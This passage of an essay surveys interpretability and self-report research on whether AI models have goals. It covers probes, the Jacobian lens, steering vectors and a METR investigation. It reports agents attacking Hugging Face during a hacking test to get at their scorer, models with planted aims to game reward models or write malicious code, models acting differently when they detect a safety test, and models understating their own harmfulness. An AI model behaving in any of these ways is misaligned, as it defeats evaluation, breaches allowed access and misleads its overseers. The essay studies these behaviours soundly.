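To apply the idea to language models, Xu and Rivera trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions received feedback on every *token* (a word or part of a word) and others on only one random token in each text. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of training from the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. The classifier also distinguished them in models trained on a different set of problems. It placed models that received feedback on ten tokens between the two kinds.

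The classifier therefore detected a trace of how the models were trained. This is weaker evidence about goals, since there is no obvious reason that feedback on one random token would make a model plan further ahead than feedback on every token. The method also doesn't identify a model's goal. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary.

Other researchers look for more specific information with a *probe*, a classifier trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probes recovered an agent's position, the location of its goal and several steps of its plan. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for an internal state that represents the next sub-goal of a programming task separately from the words the model is about to write.

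However, a probe shows only that researchers can recover a fact from a model's activations, and the model may not use that fact. Similarly, a doctor can work out a heart's rate from the noise it makes, but muffling the noise wouldn't slow the heart.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the experiment with ingredients, a probe predicted which ingredients the model would avoid. It was only 6.4 percentage points better than a guess based on how often the model avoided each one, and only for two of the five ingredients. Even this small advantage might not come from detecting the rule, because a model writing a recipe for apple pie will leave out fish whether or not it has a rule against fish. The model's own answers about what it would avoid were more accurate than the probe's predictions.

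### Changing the internal state

Researchers can test whether an internal state affects a model's behaviour by changing only that state. Suppose a probe found a state in the CoinRun program that matched the coin's position. Researchers could change it to match a different place. If the character still ran to the end of the level, the program would be representing the coin's position without using it to decide where to go. If the character went to the new place, and took another route when something blocked the first, that would be good evidence that the program was steering towards coins.

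Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, combined reading and changing states in Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for states that a model could put into words, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, one of the successive stages of the model's computation, they calculated

> J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub> ]

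Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the model's state at that layer and h<sub>final</sub> is its state at the last layer, which determines the next token. The derivative measures how a small change in h<sub>ℓ</sub> would affect h<sub>final</sub> at the same position in the text or a later one. E averages this over many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a state by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and converting the result to words gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, though the model may not say any of them in a given case. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to count to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which the model never wrote.

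The lens found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to cater to the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. These words fit the models' planted aims, but a model that had only detected a bias might produce the same word. When the researchers suppressed the states the lens identifies, the model could still write fluently and, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, recall simple facts, but it struggled with complex reasoning. These states therefore contribute to behaviour, though this doesn't show that any particular one is an objective.

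Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the lens. When the researchers removed the states behind these words, most of the improvement disappeared, so those states must have been helping to produce it.

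The researchers also found states associated with "fake" and "fictional" when a model was undergoing a safety test. Removing them sometimes revealed malicious behaviour not seen before. The agronomist who studied the resting field had to consider that villagers might act differently because of what they believed, not what they wanted. With the model, researchers could change something like a belief directly, keep the circumstances the same, and see what the model did.

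But an intervention can create the behaviour it appears to reveal. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, models steered towards honesty often confessed to bad behaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Researchers need to check whether an altered model does what it confesses to, and whether equally large but unrelated changes have the same effect.

### Asking a model what it does

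Asking a model about its behaviour takes much less work than intervening, and models can sometimes describe behaviour that nobody taught them to describe. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training models on examples of a behaviour and then asking them about it. One model learned to prefer risky choices, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. Another learned to write insecure code. A third learned to play a game in which it had to get a person to say a certain word without using the word or revealing its aim.

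In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied all three cases in publicly available models. After they trained a very small addition to a single layer, the model correctly described its preference for risk every time and its insecure code 85% of the time. In the word game, the figures were 66% and 56% for two target words.

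Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's activations. The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and applying one in the other setting produced correct descriptions only about 10–22% of the time. The models may therefore learn a separate disposition in each case that affects both what they do and what they say about themselves, without needing a general ability to observe their own behaviour.

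Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) concludes that they do, and reports that models could learn to predict their own hypothetical behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested this more broadly, with 12 models and nine kinds of behaviour. They asked each model how often it would behave in a certain way, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected.

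| Prediction of a model's behaviour | Average correlation with what it did |
|---|---|
| The model's own, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction for AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about which situations produce more of the behaviour. The models evidently knew something about how AI systems behave, but little about how they themselves differed from other systems. They also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about an AI agent in general.

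The two sets of results are compatible, because Betley and colleagues asked a model about one strong tendency they had given it, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how ordinary tendencies varied between situations. A person may know that he is impatient without being able to say which queues will annoy him most. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models described themselves as more harmful after training made their behaviour harmful, and as less harmful after further training reversed this. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) notes that a model might describe itself correctly by using cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models, rather than by looking inward. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model to predict its own behaviour changes that behaviour, so its predictions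 partly describe how it behaved before the training.

Investigators may also have the reasoning a model wrote as it acted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used this to explain why about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had other AI agents label the reasons expressed by 100 of the attackers, all of which joined during the busiest hour. An agent could express several reasons. Getting information about the program that would score their work, or access to that program, was a reason for 97 agents, finding solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89, and helping the other agents for 21. The labelling agents judged that understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.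 METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and thought that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. It also couldn't query the main model involved, so it couldn't test what the agents would have done if, for example, they had already known how the scorer worked.

None of this shows that a model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues compare the states they found with *access consciousness*, meaning that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. They also point out differences from the brain, such as that the model has no loops that send signals back to earlier stages within a single pass. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison with their own theory of consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). As with Dennett's spider, we can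 test whether a model has an objective without knowing whether it is conscious.

### Comparing models with customs

A trained model resembles a custom in some ways. Training keeps changes that earn more reward, much as the girls who copied successful women kept taboos that protected babies. In both cases, a behaviour can persist because of an effect that nothing in the system represents. Asking a model why it behaves as it does may reveal only part of the reason, as asking people about their taboos did on Yasawa.

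But researchers can run experiments on models that anthropologists can't run on villages. They can give identical copies of a model different problems, remove one internal state, or repeat the training with the coin in a different place. Anthropologists usually have only one history to study, with gaps in the records. They can't raise the people of Yasawa again on a reef where moray eels are harmless and see whether the taboo on eels still develops.

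People's answers also have an advantage. A villager who explains a ceremony may draw on years of taking part in it, and an anthropologist can compare this account with those of rivals, relatives and people who have left. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about AI, so it may give a plausible account of itself that would fit most other models just as well.

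Looking inside a single model also can't show what a group of models is aiming for. The Q-learning sellers' high prices depended on the combination of both sellers' tables, so examining one table wouldn't explain them. Researchers would have to change what one member does, or what it learns from the others, and see whether the rest adjust to produce the same result.
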